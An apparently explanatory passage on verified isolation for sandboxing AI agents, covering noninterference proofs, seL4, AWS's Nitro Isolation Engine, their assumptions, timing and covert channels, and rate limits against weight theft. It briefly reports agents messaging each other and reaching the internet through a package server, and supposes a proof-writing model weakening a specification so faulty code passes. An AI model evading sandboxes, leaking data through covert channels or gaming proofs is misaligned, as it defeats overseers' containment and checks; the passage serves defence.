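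Physical attacks matter more for KNOX than for Airlock. A software agent can't attach a device to a memory module, so attacks such as TEE.fail threaten Airlock mainly if a person helps the agent. In a regulatory test using KNOX, the company under examination may own the servers and benefit from a forged record. Duddu and colleagues say their guarantees would hold against physical attacks once manufacturers add defences, but AMD and Intel consider these attacks out of scope.

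### Whether the added trust is worth it

When a supervisor and an agent run on the same ordinary host, an agent that breaks the hypervisor can also take over the supervisor. Airlock removes this danger, a substantial gain if the agent is good at finding software flaws. But the owner has to trust the processor's protections and its firmware, including 629 new lines of code that no manufacturer has adopted. Remote attacks on AMD's enclaves have succeeded, and an agent that controlled the host could try something similar. Nobody has yet had the chance to attack Airlock on a commercial Arm CCA processor.

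The supervisor's VM is also larger than Anderson's third requirement would allow, because it contains a full Linux kernel. By default, that kernel handles data arriving through the agent's socket device to save time, so a bug in this code could give the agent control of the supervisor's VM. Airlock can use an ordinary process instead, which is slower but adds another barrier.

Airlock isn't easy to adapt to the processors that cloud companies already use. An Intel TDX version would need changes to Intel's trusted firmware, and an AMD version would be even harder to build. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving the checks to a separate processor that handles the server's network and storage traffic. They cite NVIDIA's Sentry, a design for the BlueField-4 chip, as a step toward this.

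A simpler option for most builders is to run the supervisor on a second machine and make it the agent's only connection to the network. An agent that takes over its own host still has to break into the supervisor's machine, and the supervisor can send its records to an outside log, as Airlock does. This needs no new firmware, and the agent can't reach the supervisor's memory through a hypervisor bug. But it requires another machine, and outsiders have to trust the operator about what software runs there. Airlock's extra complexity makes most sense when a customer, regulator or website needs to check the supervisor without trusting the operator.

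## What a proof of isolation states and how it is made

The argument that Airlock is secure is written in ordinary prose, so a reader can check it only by following it and looking for gaps. A computer can check a formal proof, because every step follows fixed rules of logic. A proof also covers every request that a component could make, in any order, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas a test covers only the requests somebody thought to try. Anyone writing such a proof first has to define isolation exactly.

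Integrity means a component can't change another component's private data without permission, and confidentiality means it can't learn anything about that data. Integrity is fairly easy to define, because one can compare the data before and after each action, but confidentiality is harder because reading data doesn't change it, so the same comparison can't show whether the data was read.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed a solution called noninterference. A machine runs a sequence of commands from all components, then runs it again from the same starting point without component A's commands. A does not interfere with component B if B gets the same replies both times, for every possible sequence. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) expressed a similar idea by comparing whole machines. Each user of a shared computer should see exactly what they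 would see on a computer of their own.

Most earlier definitions of security were lists of who may read or write what. Lampson's trick of signalling by opening and closing a file complies with such a list because nobody reads anything forbidden, but it violates noninterference because deleting the sender's commands would change what the receiver sees.

### The definition in symbols

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the definition for a machine that moves from one state to another as components give it commands. With plainer names for some of his functions, it uses these parts:

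- `step(s, a)` is the state that follows command `a` in state `s`.
- `run(s, h)` is the state after a whole history of commands `h`, starting from `s`.
- `output(s, a)` is the reply to command `a` in state `s`.
- `owner(a)` is the component that gave command `a`.
- `purge(h, v)` is the history `h` without the commands of any component that the policy forbids to affect `v`.

If `s0` is the starting state, the machine is secure when this equation holds for every history `h` and every command `a`:

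```
output(run(s0, h), a) = output(run(s0, purge(h, owner(a))), a)
```

The left side is the reply the observer gets, and the right side is the reply it would get if the forbidden components had never done anything. Rushby suggests thinking of command `a` as an experiment in which its owner tries to learn something about the history. On a secure machine, no such experiment reveals what the forbidden components did.

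### Two virtual machines and four pages

Suppose virtual machines A and B share a pool of four memory pages, numbered 0 to 3. When either machine requests a page, the hypervisor assigns it the lowest-numbered free page and replies with that page's number. The policy forbids A and B from affecting each other.

A requests a page and gets page 0. B then requests one and gets page 1. To test for noninterference, we delete A's request and run the history again. This time B gets page 0, so the two sides of the equation differ and the machine is not secure.

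B never reads A's page, and A's data stays intact, so integrity holds. But B can detect that A requested a page. If the machines can also return pages, A can send B a message this way, one bit per round.

The hypervisor can close this leak by hiding the real page numbers and numbering each machine's pages from 0, but only while pages remain. If A takes all four, the hypervisor has to refuse B's request, and the refusal reveals to B that the pool is empty.

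Giving each machine a fixed half of the pool does work. A can get only pages 0 and 1, and B only pages 2 and 3. The table shows the reply to B's first request under each design.

| Design | A has requested nothing | A has requested one page | A has requested four pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool with real numbers | Page 0 | Page 1 | Refused |
| Shared pool with hidden numbers | B's page 0 | B's page 0 | Refused |
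| Fixed halves | Page 2 | Page 2 | Page 2 |

Only the last row is the same throughout. That arrangement wastes memory, because A can't get a third page even when B is using none. DeepSeek relaxed this kind of separation by letting microVMs share common files, which gave a 40% saving.

### Checking one step at a time

One row of a table can't prove that the condition holds for every history. Just 20 requests from A and B can arrive in more than a million orders, and a history can be any length. Goguen and Meseguer therefore developed an "unwinding theorem", which replaces the condition on histories with conditions on single steps.

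To use it, one first decides which states look alike to each observer. With fixed halves, two states look alike to B if B holds the same pages in both. Rushby's version of the theorem then has three conditions, given here for an observer `v`:

1. *Output consistency*: if two states look alike to `v`, any command from `v` gets the same reply in both.
2. *Step consistency*: if two states look alike to `v`, they still look alike after the same command in both.
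3. *Local respect*: if the policy forbids a component to affect `v`, a command from that component leads to a state that looks the same to `v` as the one before.

If all three hold for every observer, the machine is secure. The argument compares two copies of the machine, one running the full history and the other running the purged history. They start in the same state, so they look alike to B. When the next command is allowed to affect B, both copies carry it out, and step consistency ensures that they still look alike. When the next command is forbidden to affect B, only the first copy carries it out, and local respect ensures that B sees no change. The copies therefore look alike at the end, and output consistency means that B gets the same reply from both. Young's *Proof of Non-Interference* gives a similar argument in full in under three pages.

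With fixed halves, each machine holds zero, one or two pages, so there are only nine states. Showing that no information flows from A to B takes 36 checks: 9 for output consistency, 18 for step consistency and 9 for local respect. Another 36 show the same for flow from B to A. These 72 checks cover histories of every length. Real systems have far too many states to check one by one, so a proof must cover whole classes of states at once.

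No definition of "looks alike" lets the shared pool meet all the conditions. Suppose two states look alike to B whenever B holds the same pages in both. Then an empty pool and a pool in which A holds page 0 look alike to B, but B's next request gets a different reply in each, so output consistency fails. If we add the lowest free page to B's view, the replies match, but A's request now changes what B sees, so local respect fails.

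The step conditions can also catch a leak that the original definition misses. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference*, point out that Goguen and Meseguer assumed the starting state contains no sensitive information. Suppose an operator starts B from a saved snapshot that still contains A's access key. B can read the key, but deleting A's commands doesn't change what B sees, because no command put the key there. If B's view isn't supposed to include the key, two starting states that differ only in the key should look alike to B. B reads a different key in each, so output consistency fails. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* gives the name "nonleakage" to a property that covers this kind of leak and complements noninterference.

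### Stating the permitted disclosures

The invoicing agent has to send its fix to a colleague, so its policy should let information pass from the agent to the supervisor and from the supervisor to the network, but never directly from the agent to the network.

The basic definition can't express this. Suppose the agent gives the supervisor a message and the supervisor forwards it to the network. The policy forbids the agent to affect the network directly, so `purge` deletes the agent's command. The supervisor then has nothing to forward and the network receives something different, so a correctly working system counts as insecure under the definition.

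According to Rushby, Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory solution. An agent's command may influence the network if the supervisor later acts. The purge therefore keeps that command and deletes only those that no supervisor action follows. Rushby's example is an encryption device, in which the body of a message may reach the network only through the encryption unit and its address only through a bypass.

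This part of the theory has a history of mistakes. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was incorrect, and Rushby argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was too. He had a computer check the proof of his own version.

Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit must do is a separate problem. The same applies to a supervisor. A proof could show that all the agent's traffic passes through it, but the supervisor might still let a stolen file go to an approved domain. An isolation theorem's list of permitted disclosures therefore needs close reading, because the theorem doesn't restrict what passes through them.

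### From the specification to the code

The page example is a mathematical model, while a real hypervisor is thousands of lines of code. To connect the two, engineers write an abstract specification, which describes what each command does but not how. For B's page requests, the specification could be: "If a page in B's half is free, give B the lowest one and change nothing else. Otherwise refuse and change nothing."

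The code might look like this in Rust:

```rust
fn request_b(used: &mut u8) -> Option<u8> {
    for page in 2..4 {
        if *used & (1 << page) == 0 {
            *used |= 1 << page;
            return Some(page);
        }
    }
    None
}
```

The byte `used` has one bit for each page, counted from the right, and the bit is 1 if a machine holds that page. Rust's range `2..4` covers pages 2 and 3.

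A refinement proof shows that the code does only what the specification allows. The engineer defines when a state of the code matches a state of the specification. Here, they match when the bits agree with the list of who holds which page. The proof then shows that if the states match before a request, they also match after it, and the code and the specification give the same reply. For example, if `used` is `0101`, A holds page 0 and B holds page 2. The code skips page 2, changes the byte to `1101` and returns 3, as the specification requires.

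If a programmer wrote `0..4` instead of `2..4`, the code would still compile, stay within valid memory and never crash. But it would give B pages from A's half, so the refinement proof would fail. A memory-safe language can't catch this mistake because its rules don't specify which pages belong to A and which belong to B.

Once each step of the code matches a step of the specification, the engineer can prove noninterference for the short specification and apply the result to the code. The specification needs this proof because code can implement it correctly and still leak, as a perfect implementation of the shared pool would.

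The specification also has to be precise about everything an observer can see. Suppose it only requires the code to give B any free page in B's half. The code could choose page 3 when a secret bit in A's memory is 1 and page 2 when it is 0. Either choice satisfies the specification, but B learns the bit. The security proof for the specification therefore holds for the code only if the specification fixes which page B gets, or a further proof shows that the choice doesn't depend on A's data.

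### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that provides only basic functions and leaves jobs such as file systems to ordinary processes. In 2009, its developers completed what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. It shows that the C code always behaves as the abstract specification describes, and therefore never crashes.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel at that time had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each verified line of C.

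The developers wrote the proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that only a limited part of such a program can create a theorem, so a bug elsewhere may waste a user's time but shouldn't make a false theorem pass. The design resembles Anderson's reference monitor in that people have to trust only the small part that every proof must go through.

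Functional correctness doesn't establish isolation by itself, so the researchers then proved security properties of the specification. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported what was, to their knowledge, the first complete machine-checked proof of information flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. The proof covered 8,830 lines of C, whereas earlier proofs of this kind for kernels hadn't applied to the actual code. NICTA, the Australian research organisation where the team worked, explains in *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification PT 1* (2013) that the information flow theorem gives confidentiality and, together with the integrity theorem, gives isolation.

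A compiler translates the C code into the binary code that the processor runs, and a compiler bug could make what was proved about the C code false of the binary code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the binary code correctly implements the C code. Users no longer need to trust the compiler for the code this further proof covers.

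A proof for one type of processor doesn't automatically apply to another. The announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, after earlier proofs of correctness and integrity. Someone choosing seL4 to isolate an agent should check which proofs exist for their processor.

There is some evidence that the method works in practice. According to AWS, seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. AWS wrote this while promoting its own use of Isabelle, and there may be bugs that nobody has found. Still, seL4 has been in use for years, and its source code is public, so outsiders have a fair chance to find them.

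### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has applied the same approach to virtual machines in a public cloud. Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine was generally available on all rented servers that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) dates the release to June 2026 and mentions running untrusted agent code as one use for the engine.

Amazon's existing Nitro Hypervisor handles device drivers and business rules as well as isolation, and it was not designed with verification in mind. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the engineers moved the isolation code into a small new component, the isolation engine. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when each one runs, but it can no longer access them directly. For any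 operation that touches a virtual machine's data, it must send a request to the engine, which checks the request first.

The engine controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's memory addresses into real ones, as well as access to the processor's registers and to devices. An agent that broke into the rest of the hypervisor would still have to get past the engine to read another customer's memory. But it might be able to stop that customer's virtual machine from running, because none of the engine's theorems guarantee availability.

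#### How the proof works

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust that leaves out some advanced features to make the code easier to reason about. Each function has a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The proof shows that whenever the precondition holds, the function finishes and the postcondition then holds.

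Amazon Science gives the example of a running virtual processor that sends the engine a request to switch it on. The contract requires the engine to return the error `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged. Isolation depends on the second requirement, because a function could return the correct error and still change another machine's data.

To prove a contract, the proof assistant works out the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition that guarantees the required result. For `x + y`, that means the sum must fit in the available space. An unsigned byte holds at most 255, so 200 + 50 is acceptable but 200 + 100 is not. The engineer must then show that the function's stated precondition guarantees this condition.

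Isabelle/HOL has checked the following properties for the parts of the engine that the proof covers.

| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Each verified operation has the effects and the reply that its specification gives |
| Memory safety | The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use |
| No runtime errors | The code never stops with an error, and every operation finishes |
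| Confidentiality | States that look alike to an observer still look alike after each step, apart from permitted disclosures |
| Integrity | An operation on one virtual machine doesn't change another's private state |

Amazon Science illustrates the confidentiality property with two machines, each with a public and a private register. Suppose both public registers hold 0, while the private register holds 0 in one machine and 1 in the other. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private one is 1. The public registers now differ, so the program has leaked the private value without copying it.

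The engine must therefore erase memory before giving it to another virtual machine, or that machine could read what the previous one left there.

Several processor cores can run the engine's code at once, so the engine also needs locks to stop two cores from, say, assigning the same page to two machines. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove these locks correct.

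#### What the proof covers so far

AWS's descriptions of what the proof covers differ. In December 2025, Mulligan wrote that it covered "all operations" and had about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. By June 2026 it had grown to about 330,000 lines, but Saidi described it as covering only the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine.

A 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, including Mulligan, gives the most detailed list of what the proof covers. The list includes the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility operations and part of the handling of memory faults and similar interruptions. The proof doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. This account is probably the one to rely on because it is later and more specific.

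Device management is a significant gap in the proof, particularly for GPUs, which normally connect through PCI. The Nitro System handles much of its storage and networking in dedicated hardware, so it doesn't have the same weaknesses as QEMU, but isolation still depends on the code that assigns devices to virtual machines. AWS currently relies on testing for that code.

InfoQ calls the verified boundary a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud offers. That seems reasonable for the operations the proof covers, since testing can't rule out every error. But outsiders can't confirm it yet. AWS has published the general tools it used, but Saidi says only that the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, and this kind of noninterference doesn't cover what a virtual machine could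 learn from timing.

### What verification costs

NICTA (2009) broke down the work on seL4 up to the correctness proof.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Design, written as a program in the language Haskell | 2 person-years |
| First version in C | 2 weeks |
| Debugging and testing | 2 months |
| General proof tools and theories | 10 person-years |
| Proof of the kernel | 12 person-years |
| Total | About 25 person-years |

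The proof took far longer than the programming, but the team also had to develop tools that later projects could reuse. NICTA estimated that doing a similar verification again would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 person-years for engineering such a kernel conventionally.

NICTA also claimed that its proof cost $6 million, compared with $87 million for certification at EAL6, a high level in an international scheme for evaluating security products. The $87 million is exactly $10,000 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, so it looks like a rule of thumb rather than the cost of a real project. Certification also involves checks on documents and development practices that a proof doesn't replace.

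The proof uncovered about 460 bugs, compared with 16 found in testing. About 160 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification. The comparison is somewhat unfair because testing lasted only two months. But almost two-thirds of the bugs were in the design or the specification, where a programmer looking only for coding errors would probably miss them.

People verify small kernels instead of Linux because verification takes so much work. At 6 person-years for 7,500 lines, one person verifies about 1,250 lines a year. Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take 40 person-years, and a kernel of 20 million lines would take 16,000. These estimates are optimistic because seL4's developers designed their kernel to be easy to verify. At the same rate, the 629 lines that Airlock adds to Arm's firmware would take about half a person-year, provided the rest of the firmware already had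 a suitable proof.

The work continues after the first proof, because every change to the code can break part of the proof. Rechecking takes little time or computing power. AWS reports that Isabelle could check the company's proof, then about 250,000 lines long, in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. But repairing a broken proof takes skilled people, and AWS has committed to maintaining its proofs as it adds features.

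#### Language models as proof writers

Language models could reduce the labour of writing proofs. The task suits them because the checker rejects invalid steps, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof. AWS Labs' *AutoCorrode*, the collection of tools that grew out of the Nitro work, includes an experimental plug-in that lets AI agents edit and explore Isabelle proofs, and an assistant that uses a language model to search for proofs. When a user combines the two, Isabelle checks each generated proof before the user sees it. It is too early to say how much work this saves, because AWS Labs gives no figures.

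The savings should be largest on the proof, which took almost half the time spent on seL4, and smaller on the design and the specification. When a proof fails, someone still has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong. A model that can edit both might make the proof succeed by weakening the specification. In the page example, it could replace "give B the lowest free page in its half" with "give B a free page". The faulty code, which uses `0..4`, would then pass.

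People therefore have to review the definitions, assumptions and final theorem, even if nobody reads the proof. They also have to check that the proof is complete, because Isabelle's `sorry` command accepts a claim without proof. Isabelle files can contain code that runs during checking, so an agent that writes them needs its own sandbox. The final check should run on a separate machine, against definitions and theorems that the agent can't edit.

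## Keeping the assumptions of a proof true

A system can be insecure even when the proof about it contains no mistakes. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers have got around many published security proofs, and give three possible reasons: the proof contains a logical error, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the proved property is weaker than people thought. Checking the proof by computer makes a logical error very unlikely. The other two depend on how people deploy the system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

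### The processor and the start-up code

The seL4 proofs assume that the real processor behaves like their mathematical model of it, that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs within its operating conditions. Overheating, a design flaw, a flipped bit in memory or the attacks on memory modules described earlier can make these assumptions false. Ordinary maintenance measures help keep them true: error-correcting memory, current firmware, a locked room and someone who reads the hardware error logs.

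Omissions from the model are harder to notice. Suppose a team moves seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgets to clear them when the kernel switches between partitions, the groups of programs that seL4 keeps apart. One partition could leave a value in a register for the next to read. Murray and colleagues warn that their proof might still hold, because the model doesn't contain those registers. To look for such omissions, the team can compare the processor's manual with the model, then fill every register in one partition and read them all in the next. The 2013 information flow proof also assumes a single processor core, so a team that switches on a second core needs a different proof.

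On Arm, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct. Some of these lines manage the processor's stored copies of recent address translations. If the code failed to clear an old translation, a program could keep using a page of memory after the kernel had reassigned it. seL4's developers have reviewed the assembly code by hand. An operator can do little more than choose a supported processor and leave the code unchanged.

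The proof also assumes that the kernel has already loaded correctly, so it does not cover about 1,200 lines of boot code. A mistake in that code could give two partitions the same memory page before the proof applies. The proof would also not apply to a replacement kernel. Measured boot, which works like the measurement of a confidential VM, lets the operator confirm that the intended kernel started, but not that its boot code is correct.

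Amazon's customers can't make such checks themselves. Wilson (2026) reports in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that a security chip protects the servers against unauthorised firmware changes, and that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the system's architecture in 2023. That review can't have covered the finished Nitro Isolation Engine, which launched in 2026.

### The compiler and the build settings

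Users of seL4 can avoid trusting the compiler only if the proof for their processor covers the binary code and they build the kernel with the right settings. The Nitro proof assumes that the Rust compiler is correct, so a compiler bug could introduce a flaw in the engine that the proof doesn't rule out. Saidi refers readers to a white paper for details of the Nitro proof's assumptions.

Build settings can also produce a kernel that the proof doesn't cover. An old answer on the seL4 forum, *Which code is verified?*, explains that the proof covers the C code for one particular combination of options, which at the time meant one Arm processor with debugging and profiling switched off. Later proofs cover more processors, but if an engineer turns on debugging to investigate a crash and then ships that build, customers still get an unverified kernel. The operator should compare the build's settings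 with the verified ones, rerun the binary check where one exists, and confirm that the installed kernel's hash matches that of the checked build.

### Devices that write to memory directly

A network card or GPU usually copies data to and from main memory without going through the processor, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). The seL4 proof assumes that only the processor accesses memory, or that DMA devices work correctly. The kernel cannot enforce this on its own. If a driver gives a network card the wrong address, the card may overwrite the kernel, and the kernel's checks will not prevent it.

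The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) is probably the one most likely to fail on an AI server, because the server depends on a large DMA device, the GPU. An IOMMU can restrict each device to certain addresses, but having one isn't enough. QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* warns that the IOMMU on some Arm boards doesn't provide the information needed to identify individual PCI devices, so the operating system can't reliably give each device its own limits.

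An operator should list every device capable of DMA, remove the ones that aren't needed and confirm that the IOMMU can tell the rest apart. A test device can then try to read a forbidden address, which should cause a recorded error. The drivers also need checking. *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (2022) presents a general method for proving under which conditions a DMA controller stays within its permitted memory, and applies it to a USB controller. Driver developers can use these conditions as a specification. The method is promising, but a modern GPU is far more complicated than a USB controller.

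### The initial configuration

seL4 gives complete authority to the first program that runs. That program creates the partitions, gives each its capabilities and then has to destroy itself. The information flow theorem applies only from that point, and Murray and colleagues make three explicit assumptions about the result.

1. The capabilities that each partition holds match the written policy.
2. Only the timer can interrupt the processor, because the kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Drivers must repeatedly ask their devices for news instead.
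3. The first program has stored a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, in a place no partition can reach.

The third prevents one partition from learning about another by deleting a capability. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. If partitions A and B share an object and B deletes its capability, the result depends on whether A still has one, so B can learn something about A. Keeping a spare copy ensures that B's capability is never the last, so the result is always the same.

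A well-meant change can break any of the three assumptions. For example, an engineer might give a partition access to interrupts because a driver is slow without them. The operator can list all capabilities after start-up and compare them with the policy, ideally automatically at every start.

In Amazon's cloud, customers write their own network rules, and a rule that opens a database to the whole internet doesn't violate any theorem about the isolation engine.

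### Operations outside the proof

The Nitro proof does not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller, according to the 2026 conference abstract by Becker, Chong and colleagues. The proof of each verified function applies only when the function's precondition holds. A bug in either unverified part might leave the engine's records in a state that violates the precondition of the next verified function, so the proof would not apply when that function runs.

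Customers can't avoid device management, because a virtual machine needs storage and a network. They can ask AWS for a list of unverified operations and the tests that cover them. They should also ask for the date of that list, because AWS's accounts of what the proof covers have differed.

### How timing carries information

Even if all the assumptions so far are true, one virtual machine could still learn something about another by measuring how long operations take. The seL4 proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. According to seL4's list of assumptions, the hardware also has channels that the proof's model lacks.

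AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares a password with the correct one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. The program takes slightly longer when the first character is right, so someone who times the responses can work out the password one character at a time. A password of eight lower-case letters then takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

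Shared hardware creates the same problem between programs that never communicate. A cache is a small, fast memory in the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from it takes a few nanoseconds, while reading from main memory can take about a hundred. Since a cache has limited space, one virtual machine's data can push out another's. The second machine can then measure that its own reads have slowed and infer something about the first machine's activity. Any resource that both compete for, such as the memory connection or Lampson's shared disk, can leak information in the same way.

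The first machine leaks information by accident in a side channel and deliberately in a covert channel, for example by using a lot of the cache to send a 1 and very little to send a 0. A covert channel is easier to operate because the sender can repeat the message and correct errors.

Spectre-type attacks combine these traces with speculative execution. According to *Citadel* (2023), which proposes a defence, some of the most powerful variants can expose all of the victim's private memory if the attacker and the victim merely share an address space. Even memory that two components share to exchange permitted messages can therefore be a risk.

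### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is not to share the hardware. On most AWS servers, each virtual machine gets its own processor cores, along with their first- and second-level caches. Several customers may still share the larger last-level cache. AWS shows each virtual machine the real layout of the processor, so customers can work out whether they share it. On a typical two-socket Intel server, a virtual machine half the size of the largest one doesn't share its last-level cache. Customers can also pay for a whole server.

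Cheaper "burstable" virtual machines take turns on the same core, and the hypervisor clears the previous machine's traces at each switch.

Dedicating a core to each agent wastes capacity, because agents spend much of their time waiting. In Airlock's tests, the agent waited for its model more than 70% of the time, so a dedicated core would have been idle for most of each task. A 192-core Graviton5 processor could hold at most 192 agents if each had its own core.

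Cache partitioning lets virtual machines share a cache without competing for space. One version, called cache colouring, uses the fact that a page's address determines where in the cache its data can go. Suppose a cache is divided into 16 regions, or colours, and data from page `n` can go only in colour `n mod 16`. The hypervisor gives virtual machine A only pages of colours 0 to 7 and virtual machine B only pages of colours 8 to 15, so neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

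Each machine now has 512 KB of cache, so a program that regularly uses 700 KB of data will slow down. Machine A also can't use more than half of the main memory, because the colours divide main memory as well as the cache. Large 2 MB pages make address translation faster, but each one contains all 16 colours and so can't belong to just one machine. Both machines still compete for the connection to main memory.

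seL4's researchers later combined several of these measures in a design called time protection. It divides the shared caches by colour and gives each partition its own copy of the kernel, so that not even the kernel's code leaves common traces. When the processor switches partitions, the kernel clears the small caches and other stores that it can't divide, then waits until a fixed time has passed. The wait matters because the time needed for clearing can itself depend on what the previous partition did. The costs are the smaller cache, the wait and the time each partition needs to refill what the kernel cleared. The design also depends on processors having instructions that really clear all this state, and many don't. seL4's list of assumptions still excludes timing channels from the proof.

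A system with a fixed schedule can still leak information through timing. In the version of seL4 covered by the 2013 proof, a partition could overrun its time slice by making a system call just before the switch. If partitions A and B alternate in slices of 10 milliseconds, A can send B one bit every 20 milliseconds, or 50 bits per second, by either overrunning or not. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing system calls near the end of a slice, which wastes a little time in every slice. They left the choice to those who deploy the kernel, because it trades speed against leakage.

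### Why the capacity of a channel matters

Operators often can't close every channel, so they need to know how fast data can leak through the remaining ones. The time a leak takes is the size of the data in bits divided by the channel's rate. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
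|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 256 seconds | About 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | About 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | 0.26 milliseconds | About 93 days |

A channel that carries 1 bit per second is too slow to threaten the weights, but it leaks a key in just over four minutes. To protect a key for a year, an operator would have to keep the channel below one bit every 34 hours, which is hardly realistic. It makes more sense to keep the key off the shared machine, as the credential proxies described earlier do.

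Noise slows a channel but rarely closes it. If a fraction `p` of the bits arrive wrong at random, each transmitted bit carries on average

```
C = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 - p) log2(1 - p)
```

bits of information. With 10% errors, `C` is about 0.53. The 50-bit channel from the seL4 example would then carry about 27 bits per second and leak a key in about 10 seconds. Even with 40% errors it would need only about three minutes. Adding random delays is therefore a weak defence for small secrets.

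Limits on output rate work much better for weights. If a supervisor limits everything that leaves a model server to 1 million bits per second, a thief who controls the entire output needs 93 days to steal a terabyte. If the thief has to hide the data in 1% of the output so that users don't notice, the theft takes about 25 years. The limit still allows roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token.

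These figures are for stealing an exact copy. A version compressed to four bits per parameter is a quarter of the size, so stealing it would take 23 days instead of 93. The limit also has to apply to all outputs together, because ten servers that each send a tenth of the weights would finish ten times sooner than one server sending them all. The drawback is that a busy service can't exceed the limit when demand rises.

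### How guarantees combine

A proof that two virtual machines are separate doesn't rule out communication through a service that both may call. Suppose virtual machines A and B may each exchange messages with a package server, C, but not with each other. The noninterference policy for this arrangement lets A affect C and C affect B. If A uploads a note to C and B downloads it, A and B have communicated, but every step was allowed and the theorem still holds.

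OpenAI's agents did this with their package server in the July incident. A perfectly verified hypervisor under their sandboxes would not have affected the messages or prevented the agents from reaching the internet through the server.

Separating A from B here requires two theorems. The first shows that A can affect B only through C. The second shows that what C sends to B doesn't depend on what A sends to C. Together, they imply that B would notice no change if we deleted all of A's commands. A package server might satisfy the second theorem if it gave each client a separate, fixed storage area, but not if the clients shared a disk, because B's upload could fail when A has filled the disk.

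The two theorems must also use the same definition of what B can observe. If that definition leaves out time and C slows down when A is busy, B can still tell whether A is active. Murray and colleagues similarly assume that partitions can't communicate through external devices, so if two partitions can use the same network card, a separate argument must show that they can't communicate through it.

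AI services have many such connections. *Citadel* gives the example of a private inference service, which uses a network, a GPU and other processes that control access, but has to keep the model and users' requests separate from the rest of the system. A proof about the kernel covers only part of what is needed to keep them separate.

A proof of one property doesn't establish another. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the company has proved that the code that parses control messages for its servers has no memory errors, whatever arrives over the network. This prevents an attacker from taking over the parser with a malformed message, but the server could still obey a well-formed, authorised message that attaches the wrong disk.

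### Whether proofs give false comfort

All these gaps support the objection that proofs make people feel safer than they are. Descriptions of verified systems often add to the problem. InfoQ writes of "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines" without mentioning the unverified device code. Wilson dismisses claims without assurance as "veneer security", but in the same slides promises "no unauthorized information flow between VMs" without mentioning that timing may be an exception.

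An unverified system depends on nearly all the same assumptions as a verified one. Linux also needs a correct processor, compiler and boot code, and devices that write only where they should. In addition, its millions of lines of kernel code must contain no exploitable mistakes. A proof removes that last requirement for the code it covers, and leaves a list of assumptions short enough for people to check.

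There is also evidence that proofs remove real faults. seL4's page on its proofs cites a study that tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. One of them, CompCert, has its own correctness proof. The researchers found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where the program is optimised. CompCert's proof covers those stages, and they found bugs only in parts of CompCert that the proof doesn't cover. Murray and colleagues' proof also revealed channels in seL4 that surprised people who had worked on it for years. The proof took about 51 person-months, a small addition to the 25 person-years already spent on the kernel.

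The reply is convincing for code that enforces a boundary. But the objection is right about how organisations set priorities, because a team that has bought verified isolation may spend less time on the package server next to it. Most of the failures described earlier involved permitted services, excessive access or faulty configuration. A proof of the hypervisor is most useful to a company that has already dealt with those problems, or to one whose agents are good enough at finding software flaws to threaten the hypervisor.

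### Questions for anyone who claims proven isolation

These questions should go to the vendor's engineers, who ought to be able to answer in writing.

1. *What exactly does the theorem state?* Functional correctness alone isn't isolation, and confidentiality and integrity don't include availability.
2. *Which flows does it permit?* The Nitro theorem, for example, allows certain disclosures from a virtual machine, and a customer needs the list of them.
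3. *Does the proof apply to the version running here?* The answer should name the processor, the number of cores and the build settings, and explain how to confirm them on the running machine.
4. *Which operations does it leave out, and can my system work without them?* If it can't, ask how the vendor tests them.
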